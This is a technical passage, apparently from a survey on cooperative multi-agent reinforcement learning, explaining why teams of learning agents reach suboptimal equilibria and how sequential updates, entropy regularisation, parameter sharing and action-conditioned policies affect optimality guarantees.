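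Both bounds also have terms that don't shrink with time and depend on $\alpha$, on any bias in the estimates and on how strongly one agent can affect the next state. When the potential is the discounted value of a common reward, as in the fuel example, $\alpha$ enters as a single added term. The bounds contain no mismatch coefficient, but they assume that the team visits every state within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability. Even when $\alpha=0$, they bound only the Nash gap.

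### Policies of a restricted form

The theorems so far assume that each agent can use any distribution over a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, programs often restrict policies to a simple family such as Gaussians, and the agents may then fail to reach even an equilibrium.

Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) prove in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the average squared Nash gap over $K$ rounds is on the order of $n/K$ in finite games with exact softmax updates. They then construct a continuous game in which each agent picks a real number. Numbers near −0.5 and 0.5 earn a small reward, and those near −0.5 also have at most a 0.5% chance of leading to a large one. Elsewhere, the reward falls as the number moves away from 0.

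An unrestricted policy can gradually put more probability near both −0.5 and 0.5. A Gaussian has only one peak, and in this game it stays centred at 0 and narrows, so the agent tries the rewarding actions less often over time. Zhang, Balim and Li prove that $n$ agents starting from such Gaussians all find the large reward with probability at most $0.45^n$, assuming their value estimates are accurate except for the rewards they haven't found. For ten agents, this bound is about 0.03%.

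The resulting policy is not an equilibrium, because when all the agents choose 0, any one of them could raise the team's expected return by about 10 by choosing −0.5 instead. Zhang, Balim and Li propose diffusion models, which can represent distributions with several peaks, and report better results on simulated robots and other tasks. Requiring all agents to share one policy is a different restriction and affects the optimum differently.

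### Taking turns

If the agents know the model, they can replace small gradient steps with full best replies, but they need to take turns. From (a, b) in the coordination game, agent 1's best reply is b and agent 2's is a. If both keep switching at once, they alternate between (b, a) and (a, b) and earn 0 forever. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives another game in which two agents improve their actions at the same time and double the team's cost.

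Bertsekas's one-agent-at-a-time policy iteration avoids this problem. Each round starts by computing $V^\pi$ for the current deterministic policy $\pi$. Agent 1 then chooses the best action in every state, assuming that the other agents follow $\pi$ now and the whole team follows it afterwards. Agent 2 does the same given agent 1's new action, and so on through the team. The number of Q-values compared in each state is the sum of the agents' action counts, whereas standard policy iteration compares one Q-value for every joint action.

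No round can lower the value in any state. For two agents, write $(a_1,a_2)$ for the old actions in state $s$ and $(a_1',a_2')$ for the new ones. Each agent picks the best action available at its turn, so

$$Q^\pi(s,a_1',a_2')\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,a_1',a_2)\;\ge\;Q^\pi(s,a_1,a_2)=V^\pi(s).$$

Playing the new actions for one step and then returning to $\pi$ is therefore at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same holds if the team plays the new actions for any finite number of steps, so in the limit the new policy is at least as good as $\pi$ in every state.

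There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the value can rise only a finite number of times. If agents keep their current action whenever it ties for best, the procedure stops when no agent has a better action in any state, so the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium. Bertsekas calls such a policy agent-by-agent optimal.

The order of turns can determine which equilibrium the team reaches. Suppose the team starts at (a, b). If agent 1 moves first, it switches to b and the team stops at (b, b), where the payoff is 1. If agent 2 moves first, it switches to a and the team stops at (a, a), where the payoff is 2. Bertsekas uses this game with costs in place of payoffs.

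Exact best replies can also get stuck where gradient methods would not. If both agents in the crate game always push back, they are already at an equilibrium, so the procedure stops at once with a value of 0. Bertsekas expects such a starting policy to be unlikely in practice.

A single round of improvement can also produce an optimal policy. In one of Bertsekas's examples, two spiders on a line try to catch two stationary flies as quickly as possible. The starting policy sends each spider towards its nearest fly, so both may chase the same one. He finds that if the spiders improve this policy in turn at each step, they go after different flies and catch both in the shortest possible time from any starting position. The second spider to choose must know the first one's choice. Policies that use such information as an input, called action-conditioned policies, have different guarantees.

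### HATRPO and HAPPO

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to policies represented by neural networks. It introduces HATRPO and HAPPO, multi-agent versions of the single-agent methods TRPO and PPO. Both start from an identity that splits a joint change into one contribution per agent.

Let $\bar Q^\pi(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)$ be the expected value when the first $m$ agents play the given actions and the rest follow $\pi$. The contribution of agent $m$, given the choices before it, is

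$$A_m=\bar Q^\pi(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)-\bar Q^\pi(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

When we add these contributions, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

$$A_1+A_2+\cdots+A_n=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

The identity holds in every team Markov game, even when the Q-function is not a sum of one-agent terms, because each contribution depends on the earlier agents' actions.

The agents update one at a time, in a random order in HATRPO. Each agent maximises its expected contribution, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. The calculation uses states that the old policy visits, so it is reliable only if the policies change little. HATRPO therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, between each agent's old and new policies. HAPPO instead clips the objective, which removes the incentive to move far from the old policy.

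In the underlying theory, each agent scores a candidate policy by its expected contribution minus an allowance for the error. Keeping the old policy scores zero, so an agent that maximises this score never scores below zero. The total is then also non-negative, and the team's value cannot fall.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places both algorithms in a more general framework, in which the value improves monotonically and the policies converge to a set of Nash equilibria. As a policy change gets smaller, the allowance for error shrinks faster than the expected gain. So if an agent could still gain by changing its policy alone, the expected gain from a small enough step in that direction would exceed the allowance for error, and the team would not yet be at a limit.

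The identity also shows why the limit can be suboptimal. At (b, b) in the coordination game, a joint move to (a, a) raises the payoff by 1. If agent 1 goes first, its contribution is $0-1=-1$, and agent 2's is $2-0=2$. Agent 1 maximises only its own contribution, so it stays at b, and agent 2 then has no reason to move. The same happens if agent 2 goes first, because the payoffs are symmetric.

These guarantees apply when the agents know the contributions exactly, whereas neural networks only estimate them. The experiments in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used simulated robots and the game StarCraft II.

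### Adding entropy

Another approach is to change the objective so that it has only one solution. The entropy of a policy measures how random it is. For two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, it is

$$h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p=1/2$ and zero when the agent always plays the same action. It is also concave, so adding enough of it can outweigh the upward curvature of the team's payoff. In the coordination game, the new objective is

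$$F(p,q)=1-p-q+3pq+\tau\,[h(p)+h(q)],$$

where $\tau$ is the entropy weight. The second derivative of $h$ is $-1/(p(1-p))$, which is never above −4, while the payoff contributes a cross-derivative of 3. $F$ is therefore concave everywhere if $4\tau\ge 3$, and strictly concave if $\tau$ is above 0.75. Gradient ascent then reaches the same optimum from every starting point.

That optimum is not the team's original one. At $\tau=0.8$, it satisfies

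$$3p-1=0.8\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad q=p,$$

which gives $p=q\approx 0.89$. The plain payoff is about 1.59 instead of 2, because the agents still play b 11% of the time and sometimes mismatch.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove a general version for teams that maximise average reward per step. Each agent receives a bonus for entropy in each of its states, with fixed weights on the states that add up to 1. Let $\omega_{\min}$ be the smallest of these weights, and let $L$ bound the curvature of the average reward as a function of the agents' action probabilities. If

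$$\tau>\frac{L}{\omega_{\min}},$$

the new objective is strongly concave. The agents' algorithm then approaches its optimum at a geometric rate, until errors from sampling and approximation dominate. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the sampling error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. Without entropy, the same paper proves only that the gradient becomes small.

The theorem also assumes that every action keeps at least a fixed positive probability, that the starting state's influence fades quickly, and that agents far apart in the network barely affect each other. Strong entropy helps satisfy the first assumption. The theorem allows agents to see only their own local states. However, gradient methods have further difficulties when agents observe different things, and gradients that look $k$ steps ahead may address these.

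The required $\tau$ can be very large. An agent with 100 states must give at least one of them a weight of 0.01 or less, so $\tau$ has to exceed $100L$. The loss in plain reward is at most $\tau$ times the entropy of the regularised optimum, because that optimum scores at least as well on the regularised objective as a team-optimal policy, and entropy is never negative. With $n$ agents and $A$ actions each, the loss is at most $\tau n\ln A$. A small $\tau$ therefore guarantees a small loss, but it may leave poor local optima in place.

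The trade can be very bad, as in the climbing game. The game's payoffs curve so sharply that concavity requires an entropy weight of about 20. At that weight, the unique optimum has both agents playing c more often than either other action, and their average payoff is about −1.6. Without entropy, even the suboptimal equilibrium (b, b) has a payoff of 7.

Some games have a single stationary point even when the objective is not concave. In the coordination game, a weight of 0.33 leaves only one, at $p=q\approx 0.998$, where the plain payoff is 1.99, so gradient ascent can stop only there. The threshold for a single stationary point is about 0.32, less than half the weight that concavity requires. However, finding this threshold requires the payoff table, and a team that has the table could simply pick (a, a).

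A team could also start with a high weight and lower it during training. This works in the coordination game because the optimum at $\tau=0.8$ moves continuously to (a, a) as the weight falls to zero. But the theorem covers only a fixed weight. Zhang, Shi and colleagues describe entropy regularisation as "a remedy rather than a universal fix".

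## What changes when all agents share one policy?

Many programs for training cooperative agents use one neural network for the whole team, and each agent runs its own copy. Researchers call this parameter sharing. It leaves fewer parameters to learn, and every agent's experience improves the same policy. But if all the agents see the same state, all the copies give the same action probabilities $\pi_0$, so the joint policy has the form

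$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_0(a_2\mid s)\cdots\pi_0(a_n\mid s).$$

When all agents share one policy, their joint policy is symmetric. The agents still randomise separately, so they may take different actions by chance, but they can't reliably divide roles among themselves.

### Local optima are equilibria

In the two-action coordination game, agents that share a policy both play a with the same probability $p$. Their expected payoff is $3p^2-2p+1$, which has slope $6p-2$. Gradient ascent therefore ends at (b, b) if $p$ starts below 1/3 and at (a, a) if it starts above. About 33% of uniformly drawn starting points lead to the worse equilibrium, compared with 22% when each agent has its own policy.

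Both end points are equilibria, which follows from a general result. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study one-shot team games whose payoff stays the same when agents swap actions. They prove that a symmetric policy is a Nash equilibrium if it is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the shared probabilities improves it. Local optimality only rules out improvements from small changes that all agents make together, but the theorem shows that no change by a single agent, however large, can improve the payoff either.

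The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the shared policy earns $J$ and is locally optimal, but one agent could gain $\Delta>0$ by switching to some action $x$. Let every agent instead play $x$ with a small probability $p$ and follow the old policy otherwise. There are then three cases:

- With probability $(1-p)^n$, no agent makes the switch, and the team expects $J$ as before.
- With probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, exactly one agent switches. By symmetry it doesn't matter which one, so the team expects $J+\Delta$.
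- With probability at most $\tfrac12n(n-1)p^2$, two or more agents switch. The outcome may be terrible, but the loss is at most $R$, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

The team's expected payoff therefore changes by at least

$$np(1-p)^{n-1}\Delta-\tfrac12n(n-1)p^2R.$$

The gain is proportional to $p$ and the possible loss to $p^2$, so the change is an improvement when $p$ is small enough. For ten agents with $\Delta=0.1$ and $R=1$, setting $p=0.01$ gains at least 0.0046. The original policy is therefore not a local optimum.

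Emmons and colleagues cover games with many steps by treating each agent's complete plan as a single action. For policies that randomise separately in each state, the gradient formula from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. If swapping agents' actions never changes the reward or the next-state probabilities, all agents have the same averaged Q-values, and the gradient for the shared policy is $n$ times the gradient for one agent. So at a local optimum, no action has an averaged value above $V^\pi(s)$ in any state that play reaches. If play reaches every state, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

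The theorem also covers teams in which only some agents are interchangeable. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, four robots stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach the robot there and the two next to it. For each corner, the team earns 2 if the guests can get both food and drink, 1 if they can get only drink, and 0 if they can get only food. If all four robots share a policy, their best policy is for each to hold drink with probability 0.586, which earns 6.63 on average. If only robots at opposite corners share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and the team earns the maximum of 8.

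### Small errors

The equilibrium guarantee weakens gradually when its assumptions hold only approximately. If each agent's payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the common payoff, no agent can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by leaving a symmetric local optimum. If training stops at a policy within $\delta$ of a local optimum, the most an agent can gain is

$$4\delta\max_a|r(a)|.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two joint policies assign to the same set of joint actions. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.04. Both results bound the Nash gap but not the optimality gap.

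Emmons and colleagues mention cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an application. In this model, one or more robots receive the same payoff as the human, although they may have to learn what it is. Identical robots could share a policy while the human follows a separate one. At a local optimum, neither the human nor any single robot could gain by changing policy alone. If the robots' estimates of the payoff are off by at most $\varepsilon$, the $2\varepsilon$ bound applies.

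### Instability under joint changes

Suppose two taxis each choose to drive people home or to work. The team earns 2 if they choose differently and 1 if they choose the same. If they choose work with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is

$$1+p+q-2pq.$$

With a shared policy, the two taxis do best by tossing fair coins, which earns an expected payoff of 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because neither taxi can change the expected payoff while the other tosses a coin. But if one taxi raises its probability of choosing a given action by $\delta$ and the other lowers its own by $\delta$, the expected payoff rises to $1.5+2\delta^2$. Parameter sharing rules out this change. With separate policies, gradient ascent can leave the coin-tossing equilibrium after a slight disturbance.

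Emmons and colleagues prove that in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum among all product policies if and only if it is deterministic. Non-degeneracy excludes certain ties, such as a mixed equilibrium in which the agents' choices among their actions make no difference. If several agents deviate with small probabilities from a deterministic equilibrium without such ties, they reduce the team's expected return in proportion to those probabilities, while any benefit from deviating together is proportional to a product of the probabilities, which is smaller. The equilibrium (b, b) in the coordination game is stable in this sense, although it earns half the optimum.

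To see how often instability occurs, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric games with two to five agents and two to five actions, using GAMUT, a collection of game generators. They sampled 100 games of each size and type, and searched each game 20 times for the best shared policy. The best policy they found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on the game's size. It was never mixed in coordination games, where the highest payoffs always go to teams whose agents all choose the same action.

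Instability can greatly reduce the team's payoff if agents react to it separately. In the taxi game, a tiny private bonus for driving home would make driving home the best reply for both taxis. If both switched at once, the team's payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues tested this on the unstable random games, using the most damaging small change in payoffs. The average loss was between 56% and 90%, depending on the size of the game.

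The stable coordination games were often harder to search. With five agents and five actions, a single run found the best known shared policy only about a quarter of the time, because each action that all the agents could agree on is a separate local optimum. Restarting helped, and the best of ten runs matched the best known policy at least 87% of the time in every type and size of game.

### The price of identical policies

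*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced HATRPO, gives an example in which sharing a policy loses almost everything. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and earns 0 otherwise. If every agent chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected payoff is

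$$J(\theta)=2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}.$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest at $\theta=1/2$, so the team earns at most $2/2^n$ with a shared policy, but it can earn 1 with separate policies. Coin-tossing is an equilibrium here too, since the team still earns $2/2^n$ if only one agent changes its policy.

Much of this loss arises because the two groups are fixed in advance. If the team earned a reward of 1 for any even split, choosing actions by fair coin flips would do much better.

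| Agents | Best shared policy, fixed groups | Best shared policy, any even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 (50%) | 50% |
| 4 | 1/8 (12.5%) | 37.5% |
| 10 | 1/512 (0.2%) | 24.6% |

A shared policy can also be nearly optimal when the optimum requires different roles. In a game from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if all play a, and $1+\varepsilon$ if exactly one plays b and the rest play c. Robots with a shared policy would get the second outcome at most 39% of the time, so for small $\varepsilon$ they should all play a, which earns only $\varepsilon$ less than the optimum.

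*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) gives a test for teams whose agents divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose four agents can each spread one unit of effort over four tasks, and the team earns the average of the task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort by any one agent, the team earns 1 when the agents each specialise in a different task, but 1/4 when they all divide their effort in the same way. If the score is instead the average effort, specialising gains nothing.

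Agents can behave identically and still be optimal if spreading the same total effort more evenly across them never lowers a task's score. The proof replaces each agent's share of an optimal allocation with the team's average. Each task still receives the same total effort, now spread evenly, so no task's score falls.

### Telling the agents apart

The usual remedy is to give the shared network the agent's identity $i$ as an extra input. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one policy can then represent any set of individual policies, by setting

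$$\pi_0(a_i\mid s,i)=\pi_i(a_i\mid s).$$

With agent identity as an input, a shared policy can therefore represent every product policy, including a team-optimal one, provided the network is large enough. Terry and colleagues describe this result as convergence to optimal policies, but their proof covers only what the policy can represent. In the coordination game, (b, b) is still an equilibrium, and gradient ascent can still end there.

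Learning also needs something to separate the agents. If the taxis have identity inputs but start with equal probabilities, their exact gradients are equal too, and both end up choosing each option with probability one half. Any initial difference between them grows, so random starting weights or noisy gradients are enough to make their policies diverge. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested a game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait. A shared policy scored −0.64, while adding identity inputs or using separate policies achieved the optimum of −0.48.

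Identity inputs work less well in some larger teams. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on two repeated games, one that rewards agents for taking different actions and one that rewards them for taking identical actions. The table shows the average rewards, where 1 is the highest reward reached.

| Game and team size | Separate policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with identities |
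| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different actions, 2 agents | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions, 16 agents | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Identical actions, 2 agents | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Identical actions, 16 agents | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

When 16 agents had to act differently from one another, giving the shared policy each agent's identity as an input recovered little of the performance lost through sharing. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients, where an update that moves one agent towards its role pushes others away from theirs. In the game that rewards different actions, a network that received only the agent's identity did better than one that received both the identity and the state. They propose a hypernetwork, a second network that takes an agent's identity and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. In a test where four agents had to spread out, the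 hypernetwork performed about as well as separate policies.

Separate policies avoid these conflicts, but each has to learn from its own agent's experience. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports higher win rates with shared parameters than with separate ones on all ten StarCraft II maps it compares, including 91% against 13% on one map. Fu and colleagues list the same ten win rates for a shared policy that takes agent identities as input, so these results are not evidence for sharing without identities. On a map where five soldiers face six, that policy won 89% of games, compared with 35% for a shared policy without identities and 44% for separate policies. In simulated football, which involved fewer agents, separate policies did as well as or better than a shared policy with identity inputs in several scenarios.

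A team can also share parameters within groups of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) sorts agents into clusters by how their actions affect their observations and rewards, then trains one policy per cluster. This suits teams with different kinds of agents. But physically identical agents that need different roles, like the two taxis, could end up in the same cluster.

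Agents without identities can use random numbers to assign roles. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), every agent draws a random number at each step and broadcasts it, and the agents use the numbers to rank themselves. If ten agents each draw ten random bits, all their numbers differ with probability 96%. The resulting joint policy isn't a product policy, because the agents' actions depend on one another's random numbers. In games where agents must all choose different actions, the method succeeded every time with two and three agents, but training failed to converge with five.

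Ten agents can split evenly using ranks alone, with the top five choosing 0 and the rest choosing 1. Ranks are much less useful in the game with fixed groups, since only 2 of the 252 possible even splits earn a reward.

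## Does choosing actions in sequence guarantee the optimum?

Agents that rank themselves by random numbers can take different roles even though they share a policy. Agents can also coordinate by choosing in a fixed order, if each one sees the actions that earlier agents have chosen in the same step. These action-conditioned, or auto-regressive, policies remove the restriction that creates poor equilibria, but the team still has to learn good replies to actions that its members rarely take.

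### A sequence for every joint policy

The chain rule of probability splits any joint policy into one factor per agent:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s,a_1)\cdots\pi_n(a_n\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}).$$

Agent $i$'s factor is the probability of $a_i$ under the joint policy, given the state and the earlier agents' actions. If the joint policy never produces some combination of earlier actions in that state, agent $i$'s factor for that combination can be any distribution over its actions. The chain rule holds for every order of the agents, so the order does not affect which joint policies the factors can represent.

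For example, in the version of the coordination game where (a, a) and (b, b) both earn 2, agent 1 can choose its action by tossing a private coin, and agent 2 can copy that action. This gives the same joint policy as a public coin would, and agents acting separately can't reproduce that policy.

Fu and colleagues study a game in which all the agents must choose different actions. An optimal product policy for this game must be deterministic, but with four agents and four actions, an action-conditioned policy can spread its probability evenly over all 24 optimal assignments. Fu and colleagues note that such policies go beyond the usual decentralised setting, where agents act without seeing one another's current choices.

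HAPPO also works through the agents in sequence, but only when it updates their policies. Its agents still act at the same time.

### The coordination game with a first mover

In the original coordination game, let agent 1 play a with probability $p$. Agent 2 plays a with probability $x$ if it sees a, and with probability $y$ if it sees b. The expected payoff is

$$J=2px+(1-p)(1-y).$$

Agent 2's best reply is always to copy agent 1, so $x=1$ and $y=0$. Agent 1 then earns 2 from a and 1 from b, so it chooses a. The team can remain at (b, b) only if agent 2 would answer a with b, a mistake that does not lower the team's reward as long as agent 1 never plays a.

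Ordinary gradient ascent may not correct the mistake. The slope of $J$ is $2x+y-1$ with respect to $p$ and $2p$ with respect to $x$, so agent 2 learns slowly how to answer an action it rarely sees. Suppose both agents start by playing a 10% of the time, whatever agent 2 sees. Then $p$ falls to 0 by the time $x$ has risen to about 11%, and the team is stuck at (b, b).

The natural policy gradient avoids this problem here, because it improves agent 2's reply to action a at a rate that doesn't depend on how often agent 1 plays a. From the same starting point and with a step size of 1, agent 1's probability of playing a drops to 5% over two rounds while agent 2 learns to copy, then rises and passes 50% in the sixth round. With separate policies, both gradient methods lead from this starting point to (b, b).

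### A rate of convergence to the optimum

*Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a multi-agent version of PPO in which agents choose actions in sequence. It proves that the algorithm approaches the team optimum in any finite team Markov game, up to estimation and approximation errors.

The proof starts from a multi-agent performance difference lemma. Write $a_{<m}$ for the actions of the agents before agent $m$, and let $\bar Q^\pi(s,a_{<m},a_m)$ again be the expected value when the first $m$ agents play the given actions and the rest follow $\pi$. Let $J$ be the average value over states drawn from $\nu^*$, the long-run distribution of states under a team-optimal policy $\pi^*$. Then $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$ equals

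$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^*,\,a_{<m}\sim\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{a_m}\big(\pi^*_m(a_m\mid s,a_{<m})-\pi_m(a_m\mid s,a_{<m})\big)\,\bar Q^\pi(s,a_{<m},a_m)\Big].$$

Each term compares agent $m$'s current reply with its optimal reply, assuming that the earlier agents have played their parts of an optimal joint action. If every agent's reply is nearly as good as the optimal one in these situations, the team is nearly optimal.

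In round $k$, each agent maximises its expected $\bar Q$ minus $\beta_k$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its old policy. The exact solution is

$$\pi_m^{k+1}(a_m\mid s,a_{<m})\;\propto\;\pi_m^{k}(a_m\mid s,a_{<m})\,\exp\!\big(\bar Q^{\pi^k}(s,a_{<m},a_m)/\beta_k\big).$$

This is the natural-gradient update from the coordination game with step size $1/\beta_k$. For any fixed state and earlier actions, it is also a standard no-regret rule. Over $K$ rounds, its average shortfall against any fixed reply is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\log|A|/K}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions per agent. The weights in the lemma come from $\pi^*$ and stay the same from round to round, so the shortfalls of the $n$ agents simply add up. With exact updates, the optimality gap is at most on the order of

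$$\frac{nB}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{K}},$$

where $B$ is an upper bound on the estimated Q-values. The guarantee applies on average to a policy picked at random from the $K$ rounds. For a one-state game with ten agents, five actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof give about 32,000 rounds for a gap of 0.1.

The theorem depends on each agent seeing the actions chosen before its own. Zhao and colleagues first write the joint policy as a product of policies that depend only on the state, but their lemma and algorithm use policies that also depend on $a_{<m}$. If the policies were true product policies, the coordination game would contradict the theorem, because the same kind of update can end at (b, b) there. Agent 2 would need to move towards a when agent 1 chooses a and towards b when agent 1 chooses b, which a product policy can't do. In the theorem, this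 limitation would appear as an approximation error that more rounds of training do not remove.

The other assumptions are that an estimator returns $\bar Q$ with a small average error and that the policies come from a log-linear family (a softmax over weighted features) that can represent each update closely. A concentrability coefficient multiplies both the estimation error and the approximation error, and it is large when the current policy rarely produces the states and actions of the optimal policy.

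Zhao and colleagues describe the number of samples as polynomial in the number of agents, but this coefficient can be exponential. Training starts from uniformly random policies, so in a one-state game with a single optimal joint action, the coefficient for the last agent starts at $|A|^{n/2}$, or 3,125 for ten agents with five actions each. The lower bound for finding one rewarded joint action among millions therefore still applies. The theorem shows that the number of rounds can be moderate when the estimates are good, including those for combinations of actions that the team seldom plays.

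A second version of the algorithm learns from states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution, and underestimates uncertain values by design. Its statistical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of samples. This version needs a simulator that accepts any joint action, because a fixed dataset doesn't show what happens when the later agents follow the current policy.

### The team as a single agent

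Another way to prove optimality is to turn the sequence of choices into an ordinary one-agent problem. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this by splitting every step of the game into $n$ smaller steps. At the first, the single agent sees $s$ and picks $a_1$. It then sees $(s,a_1)$ and picks $a_2$, and so on. The reward and the move to the next state come after $a_n$. The discount factor for each small step is $\gamma^{1/n}$, so $n$ of them discount as much as one step of the original game. This multiplies every policy's value by the same constant, $\gamma^{(n-1)/n}$, so the ranking of policies does not change.

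Choosing actions in sequence turns the game into an MDP, so any single-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy will also find one for the team, under the same conditions. For example, if the guarantee requires the starting distribution to cover every state, that distribution must now also cover every combination of earlier actions. Gradient ascent failed in the coordination game because it started without this coverage, and the team reached the state "agent 1 has played a" less and less often, and eventually never.

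The transformation also doesn't shrink the table of values. With ten agents and five actions each, the original game has 9,765,625 joint actions in each state, while the new MDP has 12,207,030 state-action pairs for each original state. The longer horizon can also increase the number of samples needed. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten agents, the discount factor for each small step is about 0.9895, which multiplies the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ by 9.5. Ye and colleagues cite a sample bound for Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so the longer horizon alone makes the bound about 8,300 times larger. They argue that the best possible algorithm wouldn't need more samples, because it could merge the small steps back together.

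### Distilling separate policies

Once the team has learned in sequence, Ye and colleagues' distillation stage produces separate policies that agents can follow without seeing one another's actions. For each state and each combination of earlier actions, it keeps only the most likely reply, $\mu_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$. It then works through the agents in order and substitutes each reply into the next:

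$$\eta_1(s)=\mu_1(s),\qquad \eta_2(s)=\mu_2(s,\eta_1(s)),\qquad \eta_3(s)=\mu_3(s,\eta_1(s),\eta_2(s)),\ \dots$$

Each $\eta_i$ depends only on the state, so together they form a product policy. If the learned policy was optimal from every state, the product policy is too. An optimal policy gives positive probability only to optimal joint actions. The most likely action at each turn, given the earlier agents' actions, has positive probability, so the resulting joint action also has positive probability and is therefore optimal.

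The same argument doesn't work for a policy that is only nearly optimal. Suppose agent 1 has 100 actions, of which 99 earn the team a reward of 1 and one earns 0. A policy that plays the bad action with probability 1.99% and each good action with probability 0.99% earns 0.98 on average. But the bad action is the most likely one, so the distilled policy earns 0. Choosing the reply with the highest value would avoid this, since the highest value is never below the average.

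The neural-network version, TAD-PPO, instead trains separate policies to imitate the sequential one by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The separate policies that minimise this divergence match each agent's action frequencies but lose the correlation between agents' actions. Suppose (a, a) and (b, b) both earn 2, mismatched actions earn 0, and the team has learned to choose between the two matching pairs with equal probability. After distillation, each agent chooses a or b independently, so their actions match only half the time and the expected payoff falls from 2 to 1. The problem disappears if training settles on one joint action before distillation.

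Ye and colleagues tested TAD-PPO on ten one-step games with two agents and five actions each. It reached the optimum in all ten, while six other methods, including HAPPO, did not. They also designed a StarCraft II battle with a poor equilibrium. Three units face an enemy that explodes, and they can prevent the explosion only if they all shoot it instead of a nearer target. A unit that switches alone can't prevent the explosion and slows the attack on the nearer target. TAD-PPO learned to switch after about four million steps, while MAPPO, a widely used version of PPO for teams, did not.

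TAD-PPO outperformed MAPPO on four of six StarCraft II maps and HAPPO on five. The distilled policies performed about as well as the sequential ones. Each result averages only three runs, and the optimality theorem does not cover neural networks or agents with partial observations.

### Which actions an agent needs to see

When agents interact only with a few others, they may not need to see all the earlier actions. A coordination graph links two agents if their actions interact in the Q-function, which is then a sum over links:

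$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{(i,j)}Q_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j).$$

An action dependency graph has an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if agent $i$ sees agent $j$'s action $a_j$ before choosing its own. The arrows can't form a loop, since each agent in the loop would have to wait for the others.

Ding and colleagues prove that a policy $\pi$ is team-optimal, even with a sparse dependency graph, if three conditions hold. First, the coordination graph describes $Q^\pi$. Second, each agent sees the actions of every earlier agent that the coordination graph links to it or to any later agent. Third, each agent gives the best reply to each combination of actions it might see, given the other agents' policies.

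The proof works backwards from the last agent. Under the condition on the graphs, the earlier actions that agent $i$ doesn't see affect only a part of the Q-function that neither it nor any later agent can change. Its best reply to the actions it sees is therefore also its best reply to all the earlier actions. Repeating the argument back to agent 1 gives $V^\pi(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)$, the test for a team-optimal policy. With no links, no agent needs to see any earlier actions, which is the result for additive Q-functions.

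In their example, agents 1, 2 and 3 form a line. The team earns 2 if all three play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1. Suppose each linked pair earns 1 if both play 0, 0.6 if both play 1, and 0 otherwise. Without seeing one another's actions, the agents can get stuck at (1, 1, 1), because any agent that switches alone lowers the team's payoff.

Now suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's. Agent 3 does best to copy agent 2. If agent 1 plays 0, the team earns 2 when agent 2 plays 0 and 0.6 when it plays 1, so agent 2 plays 0. If agent 1 plays 1, the team earns 1 when agent 2 plays 0 and 1.2 when it plays 1, so agent 2 plays 1. Agent 1 therefore plays 0, which earns the team 2 rather than 1.2.

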